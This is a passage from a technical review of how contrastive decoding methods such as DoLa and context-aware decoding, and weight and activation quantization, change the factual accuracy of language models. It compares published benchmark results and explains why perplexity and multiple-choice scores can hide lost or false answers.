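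SLED also uses the predictions of earlier layers. According to Huang, it adjusts the final scores based on how they change across the layers, whereas DoLa compares the last layer with a single earlier one. Suppose token A's score stays at 2.0 over the last three layers while token B's climbs from 0.6 to 1.2 to 1.8. A scores higher in the last layer, but an adjustment that rewards the upward trend could put B ahead. Huang points out that a score can grow because the model has recalled a fact or followed an instruction, or because it has become more confident in a mistake. This also applies to DoLa.

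### Context-aware decoding

Huang puts many of these contrastive methods into one formula. The score of a token *w* is

$$s(w) = a \log p_+(w) - b \log p_-(w)$$

where *p₊* is the preferred prediction, *p₋* is a reference prediction, and *a* and *b* are weights. In DoLa, the two predictions come from the last layer and an earlier one, and both weights are 1. In context-aware decoding, *p₊* is the model's prediction with a supplied passage and *p₋* is its prediction without the passage. The method favours tokens that become more probable when the model has the passage.

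Context-aware decoding makes the model rely more on a supplied passage, even if the passage is wrong. Suppose a company was founded in 1978, but a supplied document misprints the year as 1987. Without the document, the model gives 1978 a probability of 0.8 and 1987 a probability of 0.1. With the document, the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, so greedy decoding still gives the right year. Context-aware decoding with weights of 2 and 1 squares each probability with the document and divides it by the probability without the document. This gives 0.55²/0.8 = 0.38 for 1978 and 0.45²/0.1 = 2.03 for 1987, so the model answers 1987, which is faithful to the document but false. If the document had been right and the model's memory out of date, the same calculation would have corrected the answer.

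Testing only on accurate passages can't reveal this problem. Huang recommends testing such methods on correct passages, misleading passages and passages that omit the answer. A certificate for closed-book questions would be unaffected, because those questions come with no passage to contrast.

A later method, contrastive decoding with abstention, mixes scores from three prompts: one that relies on the model's memory, one that includes the passage and one that tells the model to abstain. If the model has little confidence in either its memory or the passage, the third prompt gets most of the weight. Huang cautions that these weights measure the model's confidence, not whether a source is true.

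### The original DoLa results

Chuang and colleagues tested DoLa on four LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. Accuracy rose by 0.2 to 3.7 percentage points on FACTOR, where a model picks the true continuation of a passage from four options. It rose by 1 to 4 points on StrategyQA, which has questions that require several steps of reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, three models gained 1.3 to 2.8 points and the smallest lost 0.3.

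The largest gains came on TruthfulQA, a set of about 800 questions that people often answer with a myth or misconception. DoLa raised the share of answers that were both true and informative by 12 to 17 percentage points, to between 41% and 49%. For example, when asked how long to wait before reporting a missing person, LLaMA-33B answered 24 hours with ordinary decoding, but with DoLa it correctly answered that there is no need to wait.

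DoLa made decoding only 1% to 8% slower in these tests, but later papers measured larger slowdowns. *PruneCD* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported a drop from 35.8 to 30.8 tokens per second, and *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai, 2026) reported that DoLa took 1.24 times as long per question.

### Results on newer models

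Several papers have rerun DoLa on Llama 3 models, and two of them cover a wide range of factual and reasoning tests. Yu and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Decoder Layer Skipping* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) used Llama-3-8B. TriviaQA and Natural Questions are large sets of factual questions, MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and CoQA has conversational questions about a text. Each table cell shows accuracy with ordinary decoding first, then with DoLa.

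| Test | Yu and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 67.0 → 67.3 | 71.6 → 70.8 |
| Natural Questions | 37.0 → 37.3 | not tested |
| StrategyQA | 75.4 → 73.4 | not tested |
| GSM8K | 77.2 → 78.2 | 54.9 → 54.7 |
| FACTOR, news | not tested | 67.5 → 65.1 |
| FACTOR, Wikipedia | not tested | 57.8 → 54.5 |
| MMLU | not tested | 65.3 → 61.4 |
| CoQA | not tested | 67.4 → 62.9 |
| TruthfulQA, best answer | 38.6 → 38.7 | 39.7 → 38.4 |

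TriviaQA and Natural Questions are the tests closest to what a closed-book certificate would measure. Yu and colleagues' gain of 0.3 points on TriviaQA is about 33 more right answers out of 11,313, which could easily be chance. The scores of their two smaller Llama models changed by less than 0.2 points on either test.

Both papers introduce a method that competes with DoLa, so neither team had much incentive to get the best results from DoLa. Yu and colleagues' test is fairer because they chose the better of two layer ranges for DoLa on each benchmark, while Li and colleagues used the default settings of a standard evaluation program. Poor settings could explain some of the losses Li and colleagues report, but those losses still matter to a provider that would turn DoLa on without tuning it.

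The original gains do recur on older models. Sakai and colleagues tested DoLa on the four LLaMA models, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. On TruthfulQA, the share of questions on which the model ranked the best answer first rose by 1.6 to 9.3 points. On FACTOR, DoLa raised the score in ten of twelve comparisons, left it unchanged in one and lowered it by 1.7 points in another. Li and colleagues also tested Llama-2-7B, and DoLa raised its scores on TruthfulQA and FACTOR but lowered them on all five other tests. The original results were probably real for those models and benchmarks, but they were a poor guide to other tests and later models.

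Yu and colleagues offer an explanation for DoLa's weak results on Llama 3. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the earlier layer's prediction is spread almost evenly over the whole vocabulary, with a probability of about 0.00001 for each token. On average, only 0.43 of its 25 most probable tokens were also in the last layer's top 25. If *q_M* is the same for every token, dividing by it leaves the last layer's ranking of the tokens unchanged. This would explain why TriviaQA scores barely changed, but not the drops of several points that Li and colleagues measured.

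DoLa also varies its selection of the earlier layer less than its design suggests. Yu and colleagues found that it consistently selected the first layer of whatever range they allowed. Sakai and colleagues similarly found that, with LLaMA-7B on TruthfulQA, it selected layer 16 in over 80% of cases.

### Successors to DoLa

Researchers have since proposed several methods to improve the contrast. PruneCD, from Yu and colleagues, runs the model a second time with a few layers left out and contrasts the full model's predictions with those of this weakened version. The weakened version shares 15.5 of its top 25 tokens with the full model, so its prediction carries more information than the one from DoLa's early layer. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, accuracy on factual recall rose from 67.0% to 67.5% on TriviaQA and from 37.0% to 37.6% on Natural Questions. The gain was much larger in mathematics,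 where accuracy on GSM8K rose from 77.2% to 81.4%.

Li and colleagues' method, DeLask, looks for layers that move the prediction in the opposite direction from the previous layer. It treats these reversals as a sign of hallucination and blends the layer's output with the previous layer's. On Llama-3-8B, this raised scores by 1.0 point on TriviaQA, 2.0 on TruthfulQA and 0.2 on MMLU. Sakai and colleagues keep DoLa's formula but choose the earlier layer based on where the model's attention falls in the text. Their variants often beat DoLa on TruthfulQA, but results on FACTOR are mixed. Sakai and colleagues note as a limitation that they did not test freely written answers.

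These results come from the methods' own developers, as DoLa's did in 2023, and a competitor may get quite different results. Activation decoding, another method of this kind, raised TriviaQA accuracy by 0.4 points in Yu and colleagues' test of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and lowered it by 1.1 points in Li and colleagues' test of Llama-3-8B.

### Truer answers or more answers?

TruthfulQA scores freely written answers for both truth and informativeness. Under its instructions, the model should reply "I have no comment" unless it is certain, and that reply counts as true but uninformative. A decoding method can therefore raise the combined score by making the model answer more often, even if the model also gives more false answers.

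The table shows how often this happens. The shares of false and uninformative answers are 100% minus the truth and informativeness scores, respectively. The scores for the first four models come from Chuang and colleagues, and the rest come from Yu and colleagues.

| Model | False, ordinary | False, DoLa | Uninformative, ordinary | Uninformative, DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 69.6% | 57.9% | 3.7% | 1.7% |
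| LLaMA-13B | 61.2% | 51.2% | 6.4% | 5.1% |
| LLaMA-65B | 49.8% | 45.7% | 15.5% | 5.3% |
| LLaMA-33B | 37.5% | 43.6% | 31.0% | 7.6% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 21.8% | 21.9% | 23.5% | 8.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 26.6% | 42.7% | 48.7% | 10.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 15.2% | 28.0% | 55.3% | 25.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 11.1% | 20.9% | 58.0% | 33.5% |

DoLa made uninformative answers rarer in all eight models. False answers also became rarer in the three models that gave few uninformative answers without it. In the four that gave the most, false answers became more common, by 6 to 16 points. Chuang and colleagues write that DoLa consistently improves truth scores, but in their results LLaMA-33B's score fell from 62.5% to 56.4%. In their one example of this, they asked LLaMA-33B about the effects of red shoes. It had no comment with ordinary decoding, but with DoLa it said that red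 shoes make it harder to hide.

Part of the original gain did come from more truthful answers. Among LLaMA's informative answers, the share that were true rose by 7 to 14 points at all four model sizes. For the newer models, we can estimate this share only by assuming that every uninformative answer counted as true. On that assumption, it rose by about 4 points for Mistral and the smallest Llama 3 model and fell by 4 to 5 points for the two larger ones. The two papers used different automatic judges, because the one Chuang and colleagues used is no longer available, so small differences between their results mean little.

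Suppose an assessor wanted to certify that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gives false answers to fewer than 15% of questions like these. Assuming error-free scoring, the model would pass with greedy decoding, at 11.1%, and fail with DoLa, at 20.9%. But DoLa also raises the model's combined score for truth and informativeness from 37 to 53, so a provider could turn on this factuality method and report a better benchmark score while nearly doubling the number of false answers.

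Some of the change may come from a repetition penalty rather than from contrasting layers. Chuang and colleagues pair DoLa with this penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared, and Yu and colleagues use the same one. If the penalty also covers the instructions, it makes "I have no comment" less likely, because the instructions contain that phrase. Running greedy decoding with the same penalty would show how much of the change the penalty causes.

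PruneCD's result on TruthfulQA also depends on a quirk of the scoring. It raised the truth score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 88.9% to 92.8% and the informativeness score from 42.0% to 85.2%. Yu and colleagues explain that the model often wrote "I have no comment" followed by a short reason for its uncertainty, which earned full marks on both scales. Such a reply may be more helpful than a bare refusal, but it doesn't answer the question. Yu and colleagues also chose which layers to leave out by how those layers affected results on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, so the method's gains on this benchmark are weaker evidence than its gains elsewhere.

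### Problems with multiple-choice scores

Many of the reported gains come from tests that score the probabilities a model assigns to a list of answers, without having it generate any text. TruthfulQA has several such scores. MC1 is the share of questions on which the best true answer gets a higher probability than every false one. MC2 is the share of the listed answers' total probability that goes to the true ones.

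MC2 can rise without any change in how the model ranks the answers. If a true answer has 60% of the probability and a false one has 40%, MC2 is 60%. A method that shifts these probabilities to 90% and 10% raises MC2 by 30 points, even though the model already ranked the true answer first. DoLa's original results fit this pattern. For LLaMA-65B, MC2 rose from 46.9% to 64.6%, while MC1 rose only from 30.8% to 31.1%. Sakai and colleagues found that DoLa produces sharply concentrated scores, with a larger gap between the top true answer and the top false one than their own variants produce.

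MC1 and MC2 can move in opposite directions. *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch For LLMs?* (Bi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that DoLa raised Llama-2-7B-chat's MC2 score from 54.6% to 60.8% but lowered its MC1 score from 37.6% to 32.9%. An assessor who wants to know how often a deployed model generates false statements needs to test the answers it writes.

Bi and colleagues also used FActScore, which splits a model's text into single factual statements and checks each one. With the 7-billion-parameter model, DoLa slightly increased the share of requests answered and the number of statements per answer, while the share of supported statements fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. As a result, unsupported statements per request rose from about 6.2 to 7.7. With the 13-billion-parameter model, the share of supported statements rose from 52.5% to 59.8%. Unsupported statements per request fell from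 about 13.8 to 10.5, partly because the model answered only 55.8% of requests, down from 77.0%. An assessor therefore can't predict from the method alone whether DoLa will make a model answer more often or less often.

### Side effects on documents and creative work

Bi and colleagues' main objection is that these methods make a model rely more on its memory and so attend less to supplied text. They tested this with questions accompanied by deliberately false statements. One prompt includes the statements that Stan Lee created the wrestling programme *WWE Velocity* and that the official language of the United States is German. The question is what the official language is in the country where the creator's spouse is a citizen. A model that follows the supplied statements answers "German".

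With ten worked examples in the prompt, Llama-2-7B-chat answered 81.3% of these questions as instructed with ordinary decoding and 66.5% with DoLa. DoLa also lowered the 13-billion-parameter model's rate from 86.1% to 70.2%. TruthX, which edits the model's internal values and had the best TruthfulQA scores in the study, reduced the smaller model's rate to 32.7%.

Because the supplied facts are false, a lower score on this test partly reflects resistance to misinformation. Some users would want that resistance, but a company whose model has to answer from an updated contract or price list would not. The 4.5-point drop on CoQA in Li and colleagues' test suggests that the problem extends to ordinary texts, though this is a single result. DoLa may therefore override a correct document, while context-aware decoding may repeat a wrong one.

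DoLa also makes output slightly less varied. Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025), in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, tested it on programming and story-writing tasks with Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. In programming, the share of techniques that human solutions had not used fell by up to about 2.5% compared with ordinary decoding. In stories, the variety of word sequences fell by 2% to 8%. These reductions are minor for a service that answers factual questions.

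### The developers' position, and availability

Chuang and colleagues acknowledged from the start that DoLa can't correct false information the model learned in training and that it did not improve factuality in a small GPT-2 model. In a later poster, they list follow-up work that found DoLa useful in models that process images, in models fine-tuned for factuality and in combination with other decoding methods. They make a case there for wider use but do not address the weak results on Llama 3 or the increase in false answers.

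Anyone who runs an open-weight model can try DoLa. Yu and colleagues used the version in Hugging Face's open-source Transformers library. Lee and colleagues released their code for factual-nucleus sampling. DoLa requires access to the model's intermediate layers and context-aware decoding requires its token scores, so a customer who can only exchange text with a hosted model has to rely on the provider to apply either method. All the DoLa results above come from researchers running open models, so they aren't evidence that any commercial provider uses it.

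If a provider used DoLa, an assessor would need to know the range of layers, the probability cutoff and the repetition penalty to reproduce its answers. Chuang and colleagues used the later layers for TruthfulQA and the earlier ones for FACTOR and reasoning tasks, because those ranges did best in validation.

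## Which facts does a model lose when its numbers are rounded?

Unlike decoding settings, quantization changes the model's probabilities themselves, because the model computes them from rounded numbers. Rounding to 8 bits rarely has a measurable effect on how many facts a model can recall. At 4 bits, the reported losses range from none visible in a 27-billion-parameter model to more than a quarter of the right answers in a 4-billion-parameter one. Most studies find that models lose obscure facts first, and perplexity, the usual quality check, changes little with this loss. The measurements below are counts of right answers, so a lost answer may have become a false statement or "I don't know".

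### Rounding to a grid

To store a number in a few bits, software moves it to the nearest point on an evenly spaced grid. Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, use a symmetric grid, with as many levels below zero as above it. The distance between neighbouring levels, called the step, is

$$s = \frac{\alpha \cdot \max|h|}{2^{b-1}-1}$$

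where max|*h*| is the largest absolute value in a group of numbers, *b* is the number of bits and *α* is the clipping ratio, which is 1 if the software does no clipping. The software divides each number by the step and stores the nearest whole number. Multiplying by the step later gives back an approximation of the original.

With 4 bits, the denominator is 7 and the whole numbers run from −7 to 7. If the largest value in the group is 7, the step is 1, and 2.6 becomes 3. If the group contains an outlier of 70, the step is 10, and 2.6 becomes 0, as does every other value between −5 and 5. One outlier can therefore turn most of the other values in its group into 0.

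Clipping shrinks the grid but makes the outlier less accurate. With a clipping ratio of 0.1, the step in the example returns to 1 and 2.6 rounds to 3 again, but the outlier of 70 becomes 7. Sathyanarayanan and Xu got the lowest perplexity with much less clipping, at ratios between 0.6 and 0.7 for most models.

Rotation mixes the numbers before rounding so that no single value dominates. For example, direct rounding to 4 bits turns the group 70, 2.6, 2.6, 2.6 into 70, 0, 0, 0. A rotation can first replace the four numbers with four halved sums. One adds all four numbers and gives 38.9, while each of the other three subtracts two of the 2.6s and gives 33.7. The pattern of plus and minus signs in these sums is a Hadamard matrix. The rounding step falls from 10 to 5.6, and after rounding and reversing the rotation, the software gets back 69.5, 2.8, 2.8, 2.8. Real groups contain thousands of values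 and are not recovered this accurately, but rotation spreads the outlier's size over the whole group in the same way.

### What a provider can round

A provider can round three sets of numbers. *Weight-only* quantization, such as W4A16, makes the model smaller by rounding the stored weights, but keeps the activations, the intermediate values, in 16 bits. *Activation* quantization, as in W4A4, also rounds the activations, so that the chip can do its arithmetic with short numbers. *Cache* quantization rounds the values that the software stores for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. This cache takes a lot of memory in long conversations. In *Benchmarking Qwen3.8 27B quantizations*, a post on the company Quesma's blog, Migdał puts its size at about 2.3 GB per 32,000 tokens for a model with 27 billion parameters.

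Activations are harder to round than weights because they contain extreme outliers. In the models that Sathyanarayanan and Xu tested, the largest value in a layer's input was on average 7 to 47 times the typical size (the root mean square). At a ratio of 47, rounding to 4 bits turns every value smaller than about 3.4 times the typical size into zero. In the most extreme type of input, 93% to 98% of the values rounded to zero, and models with 4-bit activations were unusable without rotation. A full rotation lowered the ratio to between 3.5 and 3.9 and the share of zeros to about a fifth.

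Four names come up often in descriptions of quantized models:

- GPTQ is a method for rounding weights that uses estimates of how each weight affects a layer's output to limit the damage.
- AWQ is another method for weights, which looks at the activations to find the weights that need the most protection.
- FP8 is an 8-bit floating-point format, with levels that lie closer together near zero.
- GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, an open-source program for running models on personal computers. Its "K-quants" give sensitive parts of a model more bits than the rest.

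The number in a GGUF file's name can be lower than the average number of bits used per weight. Migdał's original 16-bit model takes up 55 GB. The version called Q4_K_M takes up 17 GB, or about 5 bits per weight, and a version labelled 2-bit takes up 10.7 GB, or about 3 bits per weight.

### What perplexity leaves out

Developers usually check a quantized model by its perplexity on ordinary text, often Wikipedia articles. For a text of *n* tokens, the formula is

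$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(\text{token}_i \mid \text{earlier tokens})\right)$$

A perplexity of 8 means the model gives the actual next token a geometric mean probability of one in eight. Perplexity is easy to measure because it needs no questions or answers.

Suppose a 100-token passage contains one rare date, and quantization cuts the model's probability for that date from 50% to 5%. The model has probably lost the fact, but perplexity rises by only 2.3%. If quantization instead cuts the probability of every token in the passage by a tenth, perplexity rises by 11%, although the model may still rank every correct token first.

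*Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (2026) also uses this difference between ranking and confidence to explain its results. In compressed models, the correlation between perplexity and accuracy was 0.77 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a passage, but only 0.20 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. In *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), perplexity ranked compressed models correctly for financial classification tasks but not for questions that require numbers. GPTQ had better perplexity than AWQ but did worse on all the numerical tests.

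### Four-bit activations in four small models

Sathyanarayanan and Xu compared how rounding affects perplexity and factual recall. They took four models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, rotated the input to every linear layer and rounded it to 4 bits. Each version answered 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and 1,000 from Natural Questions without documents. At the best settings, perplexity rose by 6% to 16%, while closed-book accuracy fell by 10% to 23% of its original level. Accuracy fell much less when the question came with a short passage containing the answer.

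The table shows the TriviaQA results, with perplexity in brackets. The last column adds 4-bit weights, which Sathyanarayanan and Xu rounded with GPTQ. Qwen3-4B appears twice because they rotated one of its inputs in two ways.

| Model | Original | 4-bit activations | 4-bit activations and weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 56.2% (7.81) | 50.3% (8.36) | 42.9% (8.74) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 53.4% (8.73) | 45.9% (9.27) | 44.1% (9.53) |
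| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.5% (9.39) | 29.6% (10.86) | 26.1% (11.25) |
| Qwen3-4B, full rotation | 47.3% (7.90) | 41.1% (8.67) | 38.5% (8.90) |
| Qwen3-4B, rotation in blocks | 47.3% (7.90) | 34.9% (10.29) | 34.0% (10.58) |

For Llama-3.2-3B, rounding both the weights and the activations raised perplexity by 12% in total and cut the number of right answers by 24%. Perplexity alone is most misleading between the second and third columns, where it rose by less than 0.4 while accuracy fell by another 7 points.

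Perplexity did rank the settings well. Sathyanarayanan and Xu compared pairs of settings within each model, and in 33 of 34 pairs the setting with the larger rise in perplexity also lost more closed-book accuracy. A developer can therefore use perplexity to choose between two similar quantizers, but can't convert a 10% rise in perplexity into a number of lost facts.

Two changes that raise perplexity by about the same amount can remove very different numbers of correct answers. On Llama-3.2-3B without clipping, rounding the activations raised perplexity to 8.84 and removed 227 of the 777 answers that the original model got right. When Sathyanarayanan and Xu replaced the rounding error with random noise of the same overall strength, perplexity was almost the same, at 8.94, but the model lost 506 answers.

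### Which answers disappeared

Under its best 4-bit setting, each model lost 139 to 164 correct answers and gained 44 to 58. If rounding only made the answers more random, losses and gains would be closer in number. Different quantizers also tended to remove the same correct answers from a given model, with an overlap 1.1 to 2.6 times what chance would produce.

Sathyanarayanan and Xu roughly estimated how widely known a fact is by counting how many of the other three models could answer the question at full precision. In three of the four models, quantization removed about half of the right answers that no other model gave and 6% to 9% of those that all the others gave, so the obscure facts were lost six to eight times as often. Qwen3-1.7B, the weakest model, was the exception, losing 43% of the former and 19% of the latter. It had only 18 right answers that no other model gave, so the 43%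 figure is very uncertain.

Models lose obscure facts more often than widely known ones, even when their original confidence in the answers was similar. Sathyanarayanan and Xu tested this by sorting the answers by the original model's confidence, since rounding might simply change answers the model was unsure of. Among answers with similar confidence, the models lost 38% to 56% of those that no other model knew and 9% to 12% of those that all knew. In a statistical model that included both factors, each additional language model that knew the answer multiplied the odds of losing it by 0.46, and confidence added little. Three such language models multiply the odds by about 0.1, which would reduce a 47% risk of loss to about 8%.

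Luck may explain part of the pattern. A model that happens to guess an answer that no other model gets right will probably lose it after any change. But a change can also produce new lucky guesses, and the models still lost about three answers for every one they gained.

This study's main limits are the size of the models and the method of rounding. The four models have at most 4 billion parameters, and a further test used one with 7 billion. All are far smaller than a leading commercial system. Sathyanarayanan and Xu also simulated the rounding in ordinary 16-bit arithmetic instead of running the models on low-precision hardware code.

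### Why "4-bit" does not fix the result

The two Qwen3-4B rows differ in how they rotate one type of layer input, which has 9,728 values. QuaRot, a widely cited rotation method, has no ready-made Hadamard matrix of that width. One workaround is to rotate the values in 19 separate blocks of 512, but this spreads an outlier only within its own block. Sathyanarayanan and Xu instead built a matrix for the full width from two smaller ones. This reduced the loss on TriviaQA from 11.2 points to 6.0, averaged over three random versions of each rotation.

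Ten of the 42 popular open models examined have widths that QuaRot can't rotate in one piece. Rotating the full width matters less where rotating in blocks already spreads the outliers well. Full-width rotation reduced Qwen2.5-7B's drop on TriviaQA from 3.8 points to 1.8 but made no measurable difference to Qwen2.5-0.5B.

Clipping had a similar effect. Llama-3.2-3B lost 5.9 points with the best clipping ratio and 11.6 without clipping. Using more bits did not always reduce the loss. Qwen3-1.7B lost 23.0 points with 6-bit activations and no rotation, almost four times its loss with well-tuned 4-bit activations.

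That unrotated version is also a case where perplexity doesn't rank models correctly. A deliberately over-clipped 4-bit version had nearly the same perplexity (14.19 against 14.98) but lost only 11.7 points. Without rotation, rounding turns many small values into zero, which did more damage in this model than its perplexity suggested. The other three models showed no such mismatch on these questions.

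A specification that gives only a bit width would cover all of these versions. To reproduce one, an assessor would also need to know which numbers the provider rounded and what rounding method, clipping and rotation it used.

### The Incompressible Knowledge Probes

Testing small models on popular trivia gives limited evidence about their obscure knowledge. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) introduces a test of 1,400 factual questions, with 200 in each of seven tiers of obscurity. The questions range from which strait separates Sicily from mainland Italy (tier 1) to when a small bridge in the Spanish municipality of El Brull opened (tier 7).

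Li designed the questions so that a model can't work out the answers by reasoning. An institution's founding year, for example, could be any of about 500, so the model has to store about 9 bits of information to identify it. GPT-5 wrote 401 of the questions, mostly easy ones. Another 557 come from Wikidata, a public database, and 345 ask about the work of computer scientists. Li added the remaining 97 by hand or from other sources.

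Six reference models determine the tiers. For example, a question belongs to tier 3 if Qwen3 32B answers it correctly and the smaller Qwen2.5 7B does not. All models answer at temperature zero, and another language model grades the answers. The score is the average share of correct answers across the tiers, with no penalty for wrong answers. Among 93 open models, a tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score.

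### Fifty-five versions of one model

In *Quantization hurts knowledge nonlinearly*, Migdał used these questions to test 55 quantized versions of Qwen3.6 27B, an open model from Alibaba. Some versions came from Unsloth and Bartowski, two well-known suppliers of quantized files, and Migdał made others with llama.cpp. The study is also a post on Quesma's blog, not a peer-reviewed paper, and it covers only one model. It is still useful because no other study here compares so many versions of the same weights.

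Versions with 5 bits or more scored the same as the original. Migdał thinks a good 4-bit version is probably fine too. Scores dropped at 3 bits and fell further at 2 bits, and the most obscure facts were lost first. A test of this size could miss a loss of about one point in any single version, so versions that scored the same may still have lost some facts.

The evidence for the order in which facts disappeared comes mostly from the middle tiers. The original model answered 99.5% of tier 1 correctly, 97.5% of tier 2, 78.5% of tier 3, 38% of tier 4 and 10% of tier 5. In tiers 6 and 7 it got only 3% and 4% right, or about six and eight questions, so there were few correct answers to lose. The scoring also counts "I don't know" as a miss, so a version that gave that answer more often would appear to have lost facts even if it hadn't.

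Across the versions, accuracy tracked a measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities *p* of the original model with the probabilities *q* of the quantized one:

$$D = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The divergence is zero if the two models assign identical probabilities. Suppose the original gives Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne 67%, 24% and 9%, and the quantized version gives them 50%, 30% and 20%. The divergence is about 0.07, even though both versions rank Canberra first. Migdał averaged the divergence over many tokens and found a correlation of −0.98 with accuracy.

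Divergence could be a better guide than perplexity because it compares the whole list of probabilities at each token and can't fall below zero, so changes accumulate. Perplexity uses only the probability of the token that actually comes next, and a gain on one token can cancel a loss on another. But the close fit describes versions of one model, so an assessor can't use it to predict how many facts a different model would lose at the same divergence. Computing divergence also requires the original model's probabilities.

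Migdał's results look milder than Sathyanarayanan and Xu's, at least partly because the set-ups differ. Migdał rounded only the weights and used a model about seven times as large as the largest of the four in Sathyanarayanan and Xu's main tests. Migdał's 4-bit files also use more than 4 bits per weight on average.

### Knowledge and skill

Rounding may affect factual recall and problem-solving differently. In the tests of the newer Qwen3.8 27B, Migdał found no noticeable difference between the original and the 4-bit version in answering graduate-level science questions, following instructions about format and content, or programming. A 2-bit version did somewhat worse on science and programming but followed instructions equally well. At 1 bit, the model did no better than random guessing on the science questions.

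Together with the earlier results, this suggests that 2-bit rounding can damage knowledge more than skill, but the two sets of tests used different models. *Task-Stratified Knowledge Scaling Laws for Post-Training Quantized Large Language Models* (2025) fits separate formulas for memory, application and reasoning. In contrast, it finds that reasoning depends most on the number of bits, possibly because small errors add up over a long chain of steps. It also finds that calibration data, the sample text that methods such as GPTQ use to decide how to round, affects memory more than application. Two 4-bit versions made with different sample texts could therefore retain different facts.

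Files with the same name may contain different rounded weights. Unsloth replaced several of the Qwen3.8 files on 19 August 2026, and Migdał notes that the exact files used in most of the tests are no longer available.

### Small models and rare words

In *Saying, Not Knowing*, Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026) tested 27 models of the kind that people run on home computers, with 0.35 to 14 billion parameters. They tested the models in a series of GGUF versions, down to one with about 2.6 bits per weight. Each version had to define 429 rare English words and use them in sentences.

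At the lowest-precision setting, some versions stopped working. Among the working models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, the number of correct definitions fell by 20% to 67%. Models with more than about 3 billion parameters kept most of their correct definitions. The common Q4_K_M format caused no measurable loss in any model with at least 1 billion parameters.

The small models often kept using words they could no longer define. Granite-4.0-H-1B originally correctly defined a dirge as a mournful song. Its smallest version answered that "dirge" was not an English word, yet used it in a sentence about people who take a dirge through Europe. A user who sees only that fluent sentence may not notice that the model has lost the definition.

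When Singh and colleagues repeated the test with 100 common words, all eight of the smallest models lost a larger share of the rare definitions than of the common ones, though the difference was statistically significant in only six. Perplexity did not always reflect the damage. It rose by 44.7% in one model and by 47.6% in another, but the first lost 3.6% of its definitions and the second 43.6%. Versions of the same model from Ollama and Unsloth, two popular sources, could also give different results.

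### Text learned by heart

A model can also memorise passages of its training text word for word. Sasi (2026), in *Bits and Memories*, tested this with three small Pythia models, whose training data and lists of memorised passages are public. Each model received the first 32 tokens of a passage and had to produce the next 32 exactly, using greedy decoding.

Rounding to 8 bits had almost no effect. In the 1-billion-parameter model, a 4-bit format called NF4 raised perplexity by 4% but cut the share of passages the model reproduced from 83.0% to 59.6%. FP4, another 4-bit format, cut that share to 46.0%. In the 410-million-parameter model, NF4 cut the share from 83.4% to 22.8%, though it also raised perplexity by more than 70%.

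Sasi concludes that quantization removes memorised text faster than general ability. The scoring exaggerates this contrast, because a single wrong token makes the whole passage count as lost. If errors were independent, a fall in per-token accuracy from 99.4% to 98.4% would produce the drop from 83.0% to 59.6%. The same compounding affects factual answers that a user needs verbatim, such as a quotation, a statute or a long reference number.

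### Why rare facts are fragile

The explanation starts with training, which adjusts a model's weights a little each time a fact appears in the data, so common facts shape the weights far more often than rare ones. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the updates for rare facts as sparse and erratic. It adds that training rewards good prediction of text overall, which favours common patterns, and that rare facts interfere with one another because they share the same weights.

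A fact that depends on few weights is more vulnerable to rounding. Suppose the right answer to a question scores 0.5 higher than the next-best answer, which gives it a probability of 62% if there are only two candidates. If that lead comes from one part of the model, and rounding adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5, the wrong answer scores higher about 16% of the time. If the lead is instead the sum of 25 contributions of 0.02, each with an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.02, the errors largely cancel. Their total has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so the wrong answer almost never scores higher.

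Both answers in this example start with the same confidence but differ in how many parts of the model support them. This would explain Sathyanarayanan and Xu's finding that, once one knows how many other models share a fact, confidence does little to help predict whether a model will lose it. A fact that several models share probably appeared often in the training data of all of them. The example assumes that rounding errors are independent, which is closer to the truth after a full rotation than without one.

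Storage capacity may matter too. Li cites estimates that a model can store about 2 to 3.6 bits of knowledge per parameter. A weight rounded to 2 bits can't hold more than 2 bits, so a model that has used most of its capacity must lose some facts. The losses Migdał found began at about 3 bits, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, since no one has measured how much of its capacity that model had used.

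In *Through a Compressed Lens*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for where in the model the damage appears. They tested Llama3-8B and two Qwen2.5 models on simple facts, such as a person's father or the continent of a landmark, and measured how much each neuron raised the probability of the right answer. After quantization, these contributions fell most in the last two layers of Qwen2.5-7B. In Llama3-8B, they fell in the middle-to-late layers and rose in the final ones. The measurement shows where the loss becomes visible, but not that keeping those layers at full precision would prevent it.

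The overall losses in that study were modest. Versions with 4-bit weights consistently recalled fewer facts than the original model, while 8-bit versions did about as well. Losses were largest for kinds of fact that the original model knew only in part. In two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the country where a given monument stands, quantization harmed the first step, recalling the country, far more than the second, recalling the capital. Accuracy fell by up to 30% on the first step and by about 4% on average on the second.

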